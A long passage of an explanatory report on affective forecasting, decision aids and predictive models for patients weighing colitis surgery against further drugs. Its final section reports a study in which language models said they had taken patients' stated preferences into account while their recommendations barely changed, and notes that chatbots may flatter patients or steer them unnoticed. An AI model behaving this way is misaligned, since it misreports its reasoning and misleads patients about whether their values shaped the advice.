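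| Condition | Average value, from 0 (death) to 1 (full health) |
|---|---|
| Paraplegia | 0.73 |
| Colostomy | 0.74 |
| Severe pain | 0.79 |
| Amputation below the knee | 0.84 |

People who did the exercise gave similar values to people who didn't (p = 0.20). A time trade-off value of 0.74 for colostomy would mean giving up about 31 of the next 120 months to avoid it, while people living with colostomies would typically have given up 18 months.

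The researchers speculate that the exercise changes what people think a condition would feel like but not how much they would sacrifice to avoid it. That would fit the distinction between experience utility and decision utility. If so, the colitis patient could finish the exercise less afraid of the stoma but just as unwilling to have one, and it would be wrong to count the exercise as a failure. However, participants who expected to become less upset over time gave higher values, which suggests that forecasts and trade-offs are related, though it doesn't show that changing one changes the other.

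Just telling people how long someone has had a disease seems to do no better. Wittenberg (2007), in *Inability to Induce Adaptation in Utilities for Hypothetical Health States*, asked 355 adults to use standard gambles to value mild, moderate and severe versions of an unnamed disease. She varied how long ago the disease had begun, hoping that people would allow for more adaptation to a disease that had begun earlier, but they didn't. So a sentence such as "these ratings come from people who have had a stoma for five years" may not lead readers to consider how patients adapt over those five years.

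### Learning how other people felt

All these exercises ask people to imagine the future more carefully. Another approach, which psychologists call surrogation, is to have them rely less on imagination and more on reports from people who have had the experience.

In *The surprising power of neighborly advice*, Gilbert and colleagues (2009) tested this with students and, unlike the researchers who studied paraplegia, compared the forecasts with what the same people later felt. In one experiment, women predicted how much they would enjoy a five-minute speed date. Those who saw only how much another woman had enjoyed her date with the same man predicted more accurately than those who read a profile of him. A second experiment, on how students would react to being evaluated by a peer, had the same result. The experiments were small, with 25 forecasts of speed dates and 88 of reactions to the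 evaluation.

Three-quarters of the respondents thought that a profile would help them more than another woman's rating. Yet the finding was strong enough, according to Harvard University's *Do you know what makes you happy?* (2009), for the researchers to advise people to predict how much they will like something by finding out how much somebody else liked it and ignoring the description.

According to a US National Science Foundation grant record that summarizes later work, people in Korea also made too little use of others' experience. People in these experiments expected a friend's report to be more useful than a stranger's, but the two were equally useful. That is encouraging for an aid, which can usually offer only strangers' reports. However, students at the same university have a lot in common even when they have never met. A 70-year-old who had a stoma after bowel cancer may be a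 much poorer guide for a 28-year-old with colitis.

The speed-date experiment also depended on hiding the profile from the women who saw a rating. A surgeon who tells the colitis patient that people are fairly happy after an operation has to say what the operation is. Walsh and Ayton therefore tested what happens when people have both kinds of information.

In the first of their five studies, Walsh and Ayton asked people to imagine learning from a doctor that they had a medical condition, and to predict how happy they would be after living with it for a year, on a scale from 1 (not happy) to 9 (very happy). Some participants read that the condition was kidney disease and that they would need dialysis. Others learned only that ten people with the condition had rated their happiness at 6.5 on average. A third group received both the description and the rating. The researchers excluded anyone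 who had kidney disease or was close to someone who did, which left 591 people, nearly all of them students.

People who had only the description made the lowest predictions. Adding the rating raised predictions significantly, and people who saw only the rating made the highest. But even they expected to be less happy than the ten patients. In the later studies, people still predicted less happiness than the rating when Walsh and Ayton changed the number of patients it came from or used a longer scale.

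Walsh and Ayton conclude that information about others improves forecasts but that people discount it too heavily. They acknowledge that they measured accuracy only indirectly, because nobody in the study developed kidney disease. They treated 6.5 as the correct answer after giving it to two of the groups, so any prediction that moved towards it counted as more accurate. If those ten patients were unusually cheerful, it was sensible to discount their rating. A 21-year-old student might also have good reason to expect dialysis to disrupt their life more than an older patient's.

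The study shows that people combine a figure from other patients with what they imagine. If an aid said that 80 people in 100 rated their lives at 8 after surgery, the colitis patient would probably become more hopeful without adopting 8 as their own forecast. This should reassure critics who fear that patients will defer to an average. It also means that an aid's designers can't assume that patients have accurate expectations after reading the evidence, so they would have to ask patients what they expect.

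### Videos and patient stories

The obvious worry about showing patients more of life with a stoma is that it will disgust them. Angott, Comerford and Ubel (2013), in *Imagining life with an ostomy*, studied a video of a man changing his stoma bag. They first asked people who had, or used to have, a stoma, and these people expected the video to make viewers' predictions gloomier. The researchers then gave members of the public a written description of life with a stoma and showed half of them the video as well.

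The video didn't lower predictions of mood or quality of life, even among people who are easily disgusted. Among those who aren't, it raised predicted quality of life. Angott and her co-authors consider the result promising for decision aids, and their experiment is the closest to the colitis patient's situation. But the increase appeared in only one subgroup, and the viewers weren't choosing an operation or going to have one. It is not known whether the video made anyone's forecast more accurate. People with years of experience of stomas also misjudged how outsiders would react to seeing one, so developers should test such material with new patients as well as asking experienced ones to approve it.

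Other information about stomas has had the opposite effect. *Impact of Disgust on Intentions to Undergo Colorectal Surgery* reports that people who felt disgusted by stoma information were less inclined to have surgery and remembered fewer of the preparation instructions. In the statistical analysis, disgust accounted for the whole effect on memory but only part of the effect on intentions. The researchers don't know whether patients would react the same way.

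The two studies measured different things, so both results could be right. A video might leave someone's prediction of life with a stoma unchanged and still put them off the operation. Designers who checked only predictions would miss the effect on the choice. The effect on memory matters too, because a patient too disgusted to take in the practical instructions may have a worse recovery.

Patient stories can change choices. In a 2001 experiment, Ubel, Christopher Jepson and Jonathan Baron asked people to imagine having angina, chest pain caused by poor blood supply to the heart, and to choose between bypass surgery and a less invasive procedure. Everyone saw the same success rates, but the proportion who chose surgery varied with the mix of stories from satisfied and dissatisfied patients. In a later experiment, Angela Fagerlin, Catharine Wang and Ubel found that stories had less influence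 when the success rates also appeared as a picture showing how many patients in 100 had benefited. An aid with stories about stomas could use the same kind of picture.

There is much less evidence that stories lead to better decisions. Hilary Bekker and colleagues reviewed the research for the IPDAS collaboration in 2013 and found too little to say whether adding personal stories made decision aids more effective. The treatments in the angina experiment were imaginary, so no patient could later report whether a story had given them an accurate idea of life after surgery.

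Cauley (2024) describes a newer programme for people having stoma surgery, which combines videos with a questionnaire about distress. The team designed it after interviewing patients recovering from planned operations and holding focus groups with clinicians. The pilot will show whether patients and staff find the programme acceptable, which is a sensible first step, but it won't show whether the videos improve forecasts.

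### Prompts about regret

The best evidence that correction changes decisions appears to come from *Interventions to Engage Affective Forecasting in Health-Related Decision Making (2018)*, a meta-analysis of 37 publications with 72,020 participants. It covers experiments in which researchers tried to influence health decisions through people's expectations about how they would feel. The interventions changed behaviour by 0.29 standard deviations on average, a small effect. If behaviour were normally distributed, about 61% of people who received an intervention would score above the average of those who didn't.

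But many interventions of this kind prompt people to think about regret without correcting their forecasts. For example, they ask, "How would you feel if you skipped the vaccination and then became ill?" This question gives people a reason to be vaccinated but doesn't tell them how regret usually develops. Since people tend to overestimate how bad they will feel after a misfortune, the question could make their forecasts less accurate while making them more likely to protect their health.

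The pooled results suggest that much of the change in intentions came from anticipated regret. Anticipated regret rose by 0.24 standard deviations and intentions by 0.19, but the interventions did not change how good or bad people expected to feel, which is the forecast an aid would need to correct for the colitis patient. The meta-analysis does not report a separate effect for experiments that corrected forecasts of life with an illness, so it does not estimate how well such a correction works. The effects on regret and intentions did not last until later follow-ups.

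*The hedonic expectancy gap*, a 2026 paper on why people fail to form intentions to change, reports that many studies of health behaviour show that expected feelings predict what people intend to do, but most of the theories behind them don't consider whether those expectations are accurate. That may not matter much for a vaccination campaign, because its purpose is to get people vaccinated. A decision aid for colitis isn't meant to steer patients towards a particular choice, so if a prompt about regret persuaded more of them to have surgery, that alone wouldn't show whether the aid had done any good.

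*Causes and Interventions of Affective Forecasting Bias* (Sun, Duan and Chen, 2020), a more optimistic review of research from 2009 to 2019, concludes that interventions can reduce the bias. The grant record from the National Science Foundation describes one example, in which people made smaller forecasting errors after completing a self-affirmation questionnaire, which typically has people reflect on values important to them. Decision aids already ask patients what matters to them, so they might improve forecasts slightly without mentioning adaptation. But an exercise that helps volunteers predict everyday feelings may do little for someone deciding whether to have their colon removed. The remedies that Ellis and colleagues collected from research on cancer care, such as a cooling-off period, are mostly proposals, and more than half of the 35 articles they reviewed were qualitative.

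### What decision aids achieve

Trials of decision aids involve many more people, many of whom were facing real choices. *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (2024) is the latest review of this subject by Cochrane, an organisation that publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence. It combines 209 randomised trials with 107,698 participants, covering 71 decisions. The trials compared an aid with usual care, which could mean general information, a summary of clinical guidelines or nothing.

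| Outcome | Result with a decision aid | Trials |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge, out of 100 | 11.9 points higher | 107 |
| Accurate beliefs about risks | 1.94 times as many people | 25 |
| Informed choice that matches values | 1.75 times as many people | 21 |
| Leaving the decision to the clinician | 0.72 times as many people | 21 |
| Regret about the decision | No significant difference | 22 |

A ratio of 1.75 would mean that if 40 in 100 patients made informed choices that matched their values under usual care, 70 in 100 would do so with an aid. The reviewers have moderate confidence in that result and high confidence in the others. They also found that using an aid during an appointment lengthened it by only about a minute and a half.

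These are good results for a cheap intervention, but they don't show that evidence about adaptation helps. Some of the aids may have described how people felt after treatment, but the review's main results don't separate those aids from the rest, and its outcomes don't include how accurately patients forecast their feelings. The improvement in "accurate beliefs about risks" concerns probabilities, such as the chance of a complication, and a colitis patient could learn all these probabilities and still be quite wrong about life with a stoma.

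Measuring whether choices match patients' stated values can also miss a mistaken forecast. A patient might say that avoiding a stoma is extremely important only because they have a mistaken picture of life with one. If they then choose the drug, a trial might count the choice as a success because it matches their stated value. To catch the error, researchers would have to ask why avoiding a stoma mattered so much.

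Regret scores averaged 1.23 points lower with decision aids (95% confidence interval 3.05 lower to 0.59 higher), so any effect on average regret was probably small. This is reassuring for anyone who fears that aids burden patients with responsibility for the outcome. However, patients may come to terms with whichever treatment they chose, so low regret can't show whether the other one would have given them a better life.

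### A trial that could settle the question

A decisive trial would recruit people with severe colitis who had already tried at least two advanced drugs and could safely choose either another drug or a stoma. It would randomise them between two versions of a balanced decision aid that gave the medical facts and asked what mattered to the patient. One version would add evidence on how people had felt after each treatment, including the full spread of results. The other would add practical information of about the same length, so that extra time with the aid could not explain any difference. A third group could receive the evidence together with an exercise about past recoveries, since the experiments on healthy people leave it unclear whether the exercise adds anything.

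Before and after using the aid, every patient would forecast their mood, life satisfaction and feelings about the bag or the medication, for both treatments and at several dates. The researchers would also ask how many months of life the patient would give up to avoid a stoma, because the experiment on 1,117 people suggests that forecasts may change while this figure stays the same. They would record the patient's reasons in their own words, as well as scores.

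After treatment, patients would answer the same questions at one month, six months and a year, and then annually for several years. The one-month survey would capture a difficult recovery, and later surveys would show whether a drug that worked at first had stopped working. Some patients could also report their moods at random moments for a week at a time, as the dialysis patients did. The researchers would need to track people who died, needed emergency surgery or changed treatment, and compare everyone by the aid they originally received.

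In *Using emotion to guide decisions*, psychologists studied another important decision, how graduating medical students ranked the hospitals where they wanted to train. The students reported how much they had relied on expected feelings when ranking the hospitals, and forecast how they would feel on learning where they would go. Three months into their training, they reported how satisfied they were.

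The hardest part is measuring accuracy after an aid has changed which treatments patients choose. If the evidence persuaded some very anxious patients to have surgery, the surgical patients who saw it would be more anxious on average than those who didn't, and their forecasts might be more or less accurate for that reason alone. Researchers could avoid this problem with a second, smaller trial of patients who had already decided on surgery. Half would see the evidence before the operation and half afterwards. Nearly all of them would have the same treatment, so the comparison of their forecasts' accuracy would be fairer.

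Even then, the evidence might affect how patients feel later as well as what they predict. Someone who expects to cope may try harder to get used to a stoma bag, or may be disappointed when recovery takes longer than the evidence suggested. Patients in the earlier studies of amputations and new stomas often expected to improve faster than they did. The researchers would therefore have to report forecasts and later ratings separately, because the gap between them could shrink either because patients predicted better or because the evidence changed how they later felt.

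Researchers should also define success before the trial starts. If forecasts became more accurate and more patients made choices that fitted their considered values, the aid should include the evidence, whether or not more people chose surgery. If forecasts improved but choices stayed the same, the evidence might still be worth including for the patients it reassured. If more people chose surgery but their forecasts did not improve, the designers would have strong reason to suspect that they had steered patients.

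Showing that patients ended up better off would take far more people. For a trial with an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number needed in each group is roughly:

16 ÷ d²

Here, d is the difference between the groups in standard deviations. If the evidence reduced patients' forecasting errors by half a standard deviation, 64 people in each group would be enough to detect it. But a change in forecasts can improve later well-being through a better choice only for patients who actually switch treatments. Suppose one patient in ten switches and each of them gains a full point on a ten-point scale. The average gain across the whole group is only 0.1 points. If ratings have a standard deviation of 2 points, then d is 0.05 and each group needs 6,400 people:

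16 ÷ 0.05² = 6,400

If one in five switched and each gained two points, 400 patients in each group would be enough. The Swedish study plans to enrol 500 in total, so a trial of about that size could probably show whether the evidence makes forecasts more accurate. To learn whether patients' lives go better, researchers would probably have to combine trials from several countries, or begin with a more common decision in which a corrected forecast changes more people's minds.

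## Whether a model can predict one patient's later well-being

Telling a patient that their forecast is too gloomy helps only if someone can offer a better one. The average rating of earlier patients is a crude forecast because it ignores almost everything about the individual patient. A predictive model narrows the comparison to people who resembled the patient before treatment. Researchers have built such models for several operations and cancers and tested a few in randomised trials.

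### From old questionnaires to a new forecast

To build a model, researchers need patients who filled in the same questionnaire before treatment and some months after it. An algorithm looks for combinations of early answers and medical facts that tend to precede good or bad later answers. The model uses a new patient's early answers to estimate either a later score or the chance of a meaningful change, usually defined by the smallest change that matters to patients. The researchers should test it on patients whose records it hasn't learned from, because an algorithm can fit patterns that occur only in the data used to build the model.

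*Predicting health-related quality of life for patients with gastroesophageal cancer* (Kuijper, Cara and colleagues, 2026) describes 48 models built from the records of 3,305 Dutch patients with cancer of the oesophagus or stomach. The researchers started with 78 facts about each patient, including tumour stage, blood results, anxiety and quality of life at diagnosis. Each model estimates the chance that one aspect of a patient's life, such as fatigue, will be noticeably worse three, six or twelve months after treatment begins.

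Patients can rely on such estimates only if the model is well calibrated, meaning its predicted chances match observed rates. If a model gives 100 patients a 30% chance of getting worse, about 30 of them should get worse. The Dutch models for physical functioning and fatigue came close, with an average gap of three to seven percentage points between predicted and observed rates. The models for overall quality of life also did fairly well. The remaining models covered outcomes such as emotional and social functioning, and Kuijper and his colleagues judged most of them unlikely to be usable in clinics.

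A well-calibrated model may not help an individual patient. If 30% of all patients get worse, a model that gives everyone a 30% risk is perfectly calibrated, but it can't distinguish those who will get worse from those who won't. Researchers therefore also report the "area under the curve" (AUC), the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who got worse than to one who didn't. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1. The Dutch models scored 0.79 for overall quality of life and 0.87 for physical functioning.

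The same team built models that predict the score itself. When tested on new patients, the models' predictions of overall quality of life were off by an average of 11 points on a scale from 0 to 100, and the researchers acknowledge that errors of this size are clinically significant. Suppose a similar model predicted that the colitis patient would score 65 with a stoma and 60 on the third drug. Five points might be a fair estimate of the average difference between the treatments, but this patient could easily do better on the drug.

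Even that comparison requires a model that can estimate what would happen under each treatment. Kuijper and colleagues warn that their model cannot do this, because they only observed patients after the treatment they had. If fitter patients tend to have surgery, a model will associate surgery with good results even when the patients' fitness caused them.

The predictions may also be less personal than they look. In the twelve-month model for overall quality of life, the algorithm kept only patients' initial rating of their quality of life. That rating is informative, but part of the pattern the model found may be regression to the mean. Someone who fills in a questionnaire in an unusually good week will probably score lower next time, whatever the treatment.

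### Trials with knee patients

Patients with knee osteoarthritis can choose between replacing the joint and managing the disease with exercise, weight loss and painkillers. About a fifth of those who have the operation don't improve meaningfully, so predicting who will benefit could be valuable.

Jayakumar, Moore and colleagues (2021), in *Comparison of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Patient Decision Aid vs Educational Material*, tested a tool called Joint Insights on 129 patients at a clinic in Austin, Texas. All received educational material. The intervention group also answered questions about their preferences, such as how much surgical risk they would accept, and received a report predicting their own chances of benefit and complications from a knee replacement. Their decision quality scores averaged 68.9 out of 100, compared with 48.8 for the others. The scores measure whether clinicians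 offered a choice, discussed the pros and cons and asked what the patient wanted, but not whether patients knew what to expect.

Jayakumar, Rathouz and colleagues (2025), in *Shared decision making using digital twins in knee osteoarthritis care*, repeated the comparison with 201 patients at the same university's clinic. A "digital twin" is a computer simulation of a patient. In this study, it was a prediction from a model trained on data from more than 700,000 people who had had a knee replacement. The model's AUC for predicting benefit was 0.77.

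| Outcome | Full tool | Education only |
|---|---|---|
| Decision quality, out of 100 | 84.4 | 71.4 |
| Regret after 6–9 months, out of 100 | 18.2 | 27.2 |
| Treatment matched the patient's choice | 91% | 76% |
| Knee score after 3 months, out of 100 | 51.4 | 48.3 |
| Knee score after 6–9 months, out of 100 | 69.5 | 47.0 |
| Had a knee replacement | 25% | 15% |

The differences in surgery rates and in three-month knee scores could be due to chance, but the other differences are statistically significant. Those are evidence for the tool as a whole more than for the prediction, because the control group didn't get the preference questions either. The surgeons knew which patients had the full tool, and one of the surgeons had helped to develop it. The university has a royalty agreement with the company that sells the tool, although the developers have no personal financial interest. Jayakumar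 and colleagues acknowledge that no peer-reviewed paper describes how the model was built and tested.

The later knee scores are hard to explain. The groups differed by 22.5 points after six to nine months, whereas in the earlier trial the full tool added only 4.9 points of improvement. Extra operations can't explain the larger difference, since three-quarters of the full-tool group had no surgery and did about as well as the patients who had it. The researchers suggest that the tool made patients more engaged and more likely to follow their treatment plans. Designers of a colitis aid shouldn't count on an effect this large until another clinic has found one.

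An Australian trial came closer to testing a prediction by itself. In *Predictive Tool Use and Willingness for Surgery in Patients With Knee Osteoarthritis*, Zhou, Patten and colleagues (2024) had 211 people enter the same information on a website, but showed only half of them how likely their quality of life was to improve after surgery, on a scale from 1 to 10. Participants didn't know that the trial was about a predictive tool. Six months later, the two groups were about equally willing to have surgery after allowing for a difference at the start (odds ratio 0.85, 95% confidence interval 0.42 to 1.71), but the interval is wide enough to include a sizeable effect in either direction. Eleven people who had seen a prediction were unsure which treatment they wanted, compared with 27 of the others. The prediction seems to have made people more decided, but the trial can't show whether it gave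 them a more accurate idea of life after surgery.

Jayakumar and his co-authors summarise two Canadian trials of another aid that gave knee patients individual predictions. In one, the aid improved decisions mainly by increasing patients' knowledge. In the other, it showed no clear advantage over usual care in regret, satisfaction, quality of life or how well the results met patients' expectations. The finding on expectations is discouraging because patients with better forecasts should be surprised less often.

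### Predicting a good result and predicting a good life

"Benefit" in the Texas tool means a noticeable improvement on a knee questionnaire about pain, stiffness and daily activities. *Machine Learning–Based Prognostic Models for Functional Outcomes in Spinal Cord Injury* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) reviews models that also predict physical function. A patient may reasonably care a great deal about function, but someone can climb stairs without pain and still be miserable, and many people with lasting disabilities have good lives despite poor function. An aid that presented a prediction of function as a forecast of happiness would therefore repeat the outsider's mistake.

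Research on breast reconstruction shows how much the choice of outcome matters. In *Enhanced Surgical Decision-Making Tools in Breast Cancer*, Xu, Pfob and colleagues (2023) used records from women who had a mastectomy and reconstruction at 11 North American hospitals. They trained their algorithms on records from ten of the hospitals and tested them on records from the eleventh. The same team had already built models to predict how satisfied these women would be with their breasts.

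| Outcome two years after reconstruction | AUC |
|---|---|
| Satisfaction with breasts improves | 0.86–0.87 |
| Satisfaction with breasts declines | 0.84–0.85 |
| Psychosocial well-being improves | 0.66 |
| Psychosocial well-being declines | 0.64–0.66 |

The best model of declining psychosocial well-being classified 71% of women at the test hospital correctly. Only 29.5% of all the women in the study declined, so if the test hospital was typical, a model that always predicted "no decline" would have been right about as often. Some of the psychosocial models also failed tests of calibration.

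For the colitis patient, a model might similarly predict satisfaction with the operation better than it predicts happiness. An aid that reported a "90% chance of a good outcome" would have to specify whether "good" referred to satisfaction or happiness. Even a score for overall quality of life can hide changes that matter to a patient. *Multimodal Machine Learning for Predicting Post-Surgery Quality of Life in Colorectal Cancer* describes a study in which the overall quality of life of people with rectal cancer had improved a year after surgery, but their physical and sexual functioning had declined.

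A few researchers have tried to predict life satisfaction directly. Bissoon, Gause and colleagues (2022), in *Classification and Regression Tree Model for Predicting Satisfaction with Life Scale Scores*, used records from 214 people with burns and only information available within 24 hours of admission. They wanted to find patients who might need more intensive support. Using an uncertain forecast this way is safer than using it to choose a treatment, because a patient whom the model wrongly flags gets extra help.

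According to *Artificial Intelligence in Breast Reconstruction*, a 2025 review, the team behind the satisfaction models found that 30% of women were noticeably less satisfied with their breasts after one year. The team suggested that if a model had identified these women beforehand, they would have received a different recommendation and probably had a better result. But predicting that a woman will be disappointed with an implant doesn't establish that she would have been happier with another kind of reconstruction.

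Neither the Dutch nor the breast-surgery researchers compared their models with patients' own forecasts, which is the comparison that matters for deciding whether to correct those forecasts. A model with an AUC of 0.66 might do better or worse than patients. Patients know things that no questionnaire records, and people tend to be better at predicting who will be happier than at predicting exact scores. The most accurate approach may be to give the model the patient's own forecast as an input, so that it can learn how much weight to give it.

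### The same average with different risks

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example of two life-saving procedures shows that even an accurate average can mislead. Suppose a slightly stiff limb lowers a person's well-being by 1.6 points out of 100, and total paralysis with severe chronic pain lowers it by 80.

| What happens to 100 patients | Mild effect for all | Rare catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
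| No loss, or a slight gain | 0 | 98 |
| A limb moves less freely | 100 | 0 |
| Paralysis and severe chronic pain | 0 | 2 |
| Average loss, treating slight gains as zero | 1.6 points | 1.6 points |

A model that predicted a loss of 1.6 points for everyone would be exactly right about the procedure with the mild effect. For the other procedure, it would be wrong by 1.6 points for 98 patients and by 78.4 points for two. Its average error would be:

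(98 × 1.6 + 2 × 78.4) ÷ 100 ≈ 3.1 points

That is less than a third of the Dutch model's error, so the model would look excellent by this measure. It would also match the average result exactly, although nobody who had the riskier procedure would lose 1.6 points.

An aid should therefore show the first three rows of the table and leave out the average, or put it last. It could draw 100 small figures for each procedure, with the two catastrophes in a different colour, and describe what happened to those two people. Both pictures should use the same scale and categories.

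For the colitis patient, the pictures would show how many people's lives were much better, slightly better, unchanged, slightly worse or much worse a year after surgery, next to the same categories for a third drug. The aid should also give the number of patients behind each picture, because small studies can easily miss rare disasters. If an outcome affects 2% of patients, the chance that a study of 50 patients includes none of them is:

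0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36

An empty category might mean that nobody fares so badly or that the researchers have not yet met anyone who did.

### Missing patients

A model can learn only from people whose later well-being someone recorded. The Dutch risk models included only patients who completed a questionnaire within 30 days of the date being predicted. This excluded anyone who had died by then, and probably people too ill to answer. The forecasts therefore apply to people who survive and respond, but a newly diagnosed patient doesn't yet know whether they will be one of them.

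Suppose 100 people have an operation. A year later, 10 have died, 20 don't reply, and 56 of the remaining 70 report a good life. An aid could truthfully report that 80% of respondents were doing well. Among all 100, the figure is between 56%, if none of the 20 who didn't reply are doing well, and 76%, if all of them are. The aid should show deaths separately and give the range for the rest. Few people die after elective colitis surgery, so for this patient missing replies are the greater concern, as they were in the six-month colostomy study.

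About half of the women who enrolled in the breast study were missing from the two-year analysis. Xu and colleagues found that those who dropped out were more often young and single, so the training data underrepresented patients who may have had less support at home.

### Money and support

Well-being after treatment also depends on circumstances that many models leave out. Xu and her co-authors excluded five socioeconomic and racial variables to avoid racial bias, and the knee model doesn't use race or ethnicity either. Developers have good reason to be cautious. If poor patients recover badly because they can't afford time off work, a model that includes income may predict little benefit for them, and surgeons may then offer them fewer operations.

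Leaving out income is also a problem, because the model will then tend to overestimate later well-being for patients with little money and underestimate it for those with plenty. It might be better to ask about practical support and use the answers to arrange help. If people with colitis do worse when they have no stoma nurse, the aid could show this to the patient and the surgeon instead of just giving a lower score. Collecting the necessary data takes a long time. Dixon, Derrett and colleagues (2023), in *Life satisfaction 18 months and 10 years following spinal cord injury*, interviewed people in New Zealand over a decade about their finances, relationships and surroundings as well as their bodies.

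### Forecasts that go out of date or change the outcome

A model that predicts life ten years after an operation must learn from operations done at least ten years ago. Since then, surgeons may have changed their technique and manufacturers may have improved stoma bags. The Dutch data cover patients diagnosed between 2015 and 2021, and only 74 of them had nivolumab, a newer immunotherapy drug, after surgery. *Prediction models of adverse outcomes following surgery and radiotherapy for breast cancer*, a 2026 review, describes a model that failed when its developers tested it on later patients at the same centre, but performed moderately well after they revised it. Hospitals would have to keep checking predictions against recent results and withdraw a model whose calibration had worsened.

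Forecasts can also influence the results they predict. A patient told they have a 90% chance of doing well may work harder at rehabilitation, and one told 30% may give up early. Either response would make the model look more accurate than it was. Nobody knows how strong this effect is. Mannion, Kämpfen and colleagues (2009), in *The role of patient expectations in predicting outcome after total knee arthroplasty*, began their study of 112 knee patients by noting that earlier studies had reached different conclusions about whether expectations affect how patients rate their results.

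Clinicians can also make a forecast come true. If surgeons stop operating on patients with a low predicted benefit, they will never find out which of those patients would have done well. Jayakumar and his co-authors expect their knee model to improve by learning from patients who have used the tool, but those patients' choices and recoveries may already reflect the tool's predictions. To detect this, a hospital could randomly withhold predictions from some patients and check whether the model is equally accurate for them.

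### Predicting what a patient would choose

Another kind of model predicts patients' decisions instead of their feelings. It is meant for the relatives and doctors of people who can no longer decide for themselves, for example because they are unconscious or have severe dementia. Relatives are usually supposed to make the choice the patient would have made, a standard called substituted judgement. A systematic review cited in *Paediatric Preference Prediction* found that they get it wrong in about a third of cases.

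In 2014, the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a "patient preference predictor". As *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* explains, they wanted to survey many people about their backgrounds, values and preferences in imagined medical situations. A statistical model would then estimate what an incapacitated patient with similar characteristics would want. Critics objected that a decision about someone's life should follow from that person's own values, not from what people of the same age and religion tend to prefer.

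Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, tried to answer this objection. They proposed fine-tuning a language model (training it further) on material from the individual patient, such as past treatment decisions, messages and social media posts. They argue that its predictions would reflect the patient's own reasons and might be more accurate than those of the earlier proposal. The model could also relieve relatives who agonise over being solely responsible for the decision.

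A preference predictor would not give the colitis patient a better forecast of how they will feel. *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?*, a 2025 review of the debate, contrasts substituted judgement with the "best interests" standard, under which the decision-maker seeks the option that most promotes the patient's well-being. A preference predictor serves substituted judgement, while a model of later well-being is more relevant to best interests. The two could favour different options without either being wrong. For example, some people with colostomies report good moods but would give up months of life to be rid of the stoma.

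A preference predictor might reproduce the errors that a decision aid is supposed to correct. Suppose the colitis patient has told friends in messages for years that they would do anything to avoid a stoma bag, because they believe they could never travel with one. If an emergency left the patient unconscious, the software would predict that they would refuse a stoma. That might be what the patient would have said, but the refusal would rest on a false belief. Developers could design the software to predict what the patient would choose if they knew the facts, but old messages contain little evidence about that.

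The title of *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* (2026) states another objection ("P4" is short for the personalised predictor). The dilemma could arise because relatives could read anything the patient wrote clearly about the treatment, while without such writing the software has to extrapolate from posts about holidays and football. Defenders can answer that many cases fall in between, where thousands of scattered remarks point towards a preference but no relative would have time to piece them together. Earp and his colleagues defended the proposal again in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026).

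What people write is also a skewed sample of what they think, since many present themselves online as braver or more cheerful than they are. Where that record has gaps, the language model's predictions could reflect its own leanings. Basu (2026) found in *The Value Sensitivity Gap* that such models already differ in how aggressively they recommend treatment when a patient states no preference. Patients could reduce these problems by choosing the material themselves while they are well, testing the predictor on questions they can still answer, and correcting it. But someone willing to do all that could also write down what they want and why.

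The colitis patient can still speak for themselves, so nobody needs software to guess their choice. A prediction might still be useful because the patient can disagree with it. Suppose the aid predicted that the patient seemed to value travel most, and they replied that they mostly wanted to stop being a burden on their partner. The surgeon would then have learned about a concern that no outcome model had included.

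## How AI systems steer patients while informing them

If the colitis patient disagrees with a prediction, the software might drop the subject, repeat the point more forcefully or agree with whatever the patient has just typed. Any of these responses could change what the patient believes about life with a stoma, even if the designers only wanted to inform.

### How a chatbot differs from a leaflet

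A chatbot may give two patients with the same disease different accounts of life with a stoma because one sounded frightened and the other mentioned a job. This is often useful, since a patient who worries about leaks at work needs to hear about them. But no committee can check the answers beforehand, as it could with a leaflet, which may mislead patients but gives them all the same text.

Unlike a leaflet, a chatbot can also respond to objections. If patients tell it that the figures don't apply to them, it may give more reasons why the figures do apply, or apologize and retract what it said. Cao and colleagues describe chatbots as companions that patients turned to throughout their care, so small influences could add up over weeks.

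An AI system's bias can also affect more patients than a surgeon's. A surgeon who is too optimistic about life with a stoma sees a limited number of patients, and the surgeon at the next hospital may be too pessimistic. If an update to a popular model makes it favour surgery slightly more, the change reaches all its users at about the same time. A second opinion from another app won't help much if both apps run on the same model.

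Perhaps nobody chose the values behind an AI system's answers. A patient could ask the team behind the Sheffield booklet why it gave a page to body image, but a language model learns from large amounts of text and then from people's ratings of its answers. A leaning towards one kind of treatment may be a by-product of this training that no one at the company intended or noticed.

### What four models did with patients' values

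Basu tried to measure such leanings. He prepared two short cases from notes on patients covered by Medicaid, the American public insurance for people with low incomes. One patient was having chemotherapy and had no primary care doctor. The other had chest discomfort, anxiety and a substance use disorder.

Each case came in 13 versions. One gave no preferences, and each of the others added a statement from the patient. The statements covered both sides of six issues: quality or length of life, risk, cost, the burden of treatment, natural or conventional methods, and how much say the patient wanted. One patient, for example, wanted "the safest option even if potential benefit is smaller". Four models each received every version of both cases once, making 104 trials. In each trial, the model recommended a treatment and rated its aggressiveness from 1 (most conservative) to 5 (most aggressive).

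| Model | Rating with no stated preference | Average change when the patient stated one | Changes in the expected direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 3.5 | 0.6 points | 6 of 8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0 | 1.1 points | 8 of 8 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 2.0 | 0.7 points | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.0 | 0.5 points | 5 of 8 |

The last column covers only the eight statements that should clearly make treatment more or less aggressive. The first column matters most to undecided patients. Someone who stated no preference would have received considerably more aggressive advice from GPT-5.2 than from Claude or Gemini, with no way of knowing it.

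Whenever a patient stated a preference, the models reported taking it into account, but their ratings moved by only 0.5 to 1.1 points on average. Basu also describes this shift as 3% to 7% of the largest possible change, but that maximum is 4 points, so the correct figure is 13% to 27%.

A small change in a recommendation may be appropriate. A model that starts at 2.0 can fall by only one point, and some tests for chest discomfort make sense whatever the patient prefers. No clinicians judged how much each recommendation should have changed. The experiment does show that a model's acknowledgement of a patient's preference is poor evidence that the preference influenced its recommendation. A chatbot could begin "Because travel matters so much to you" and then give the colitis patient the same recommendation it gives everyone else.

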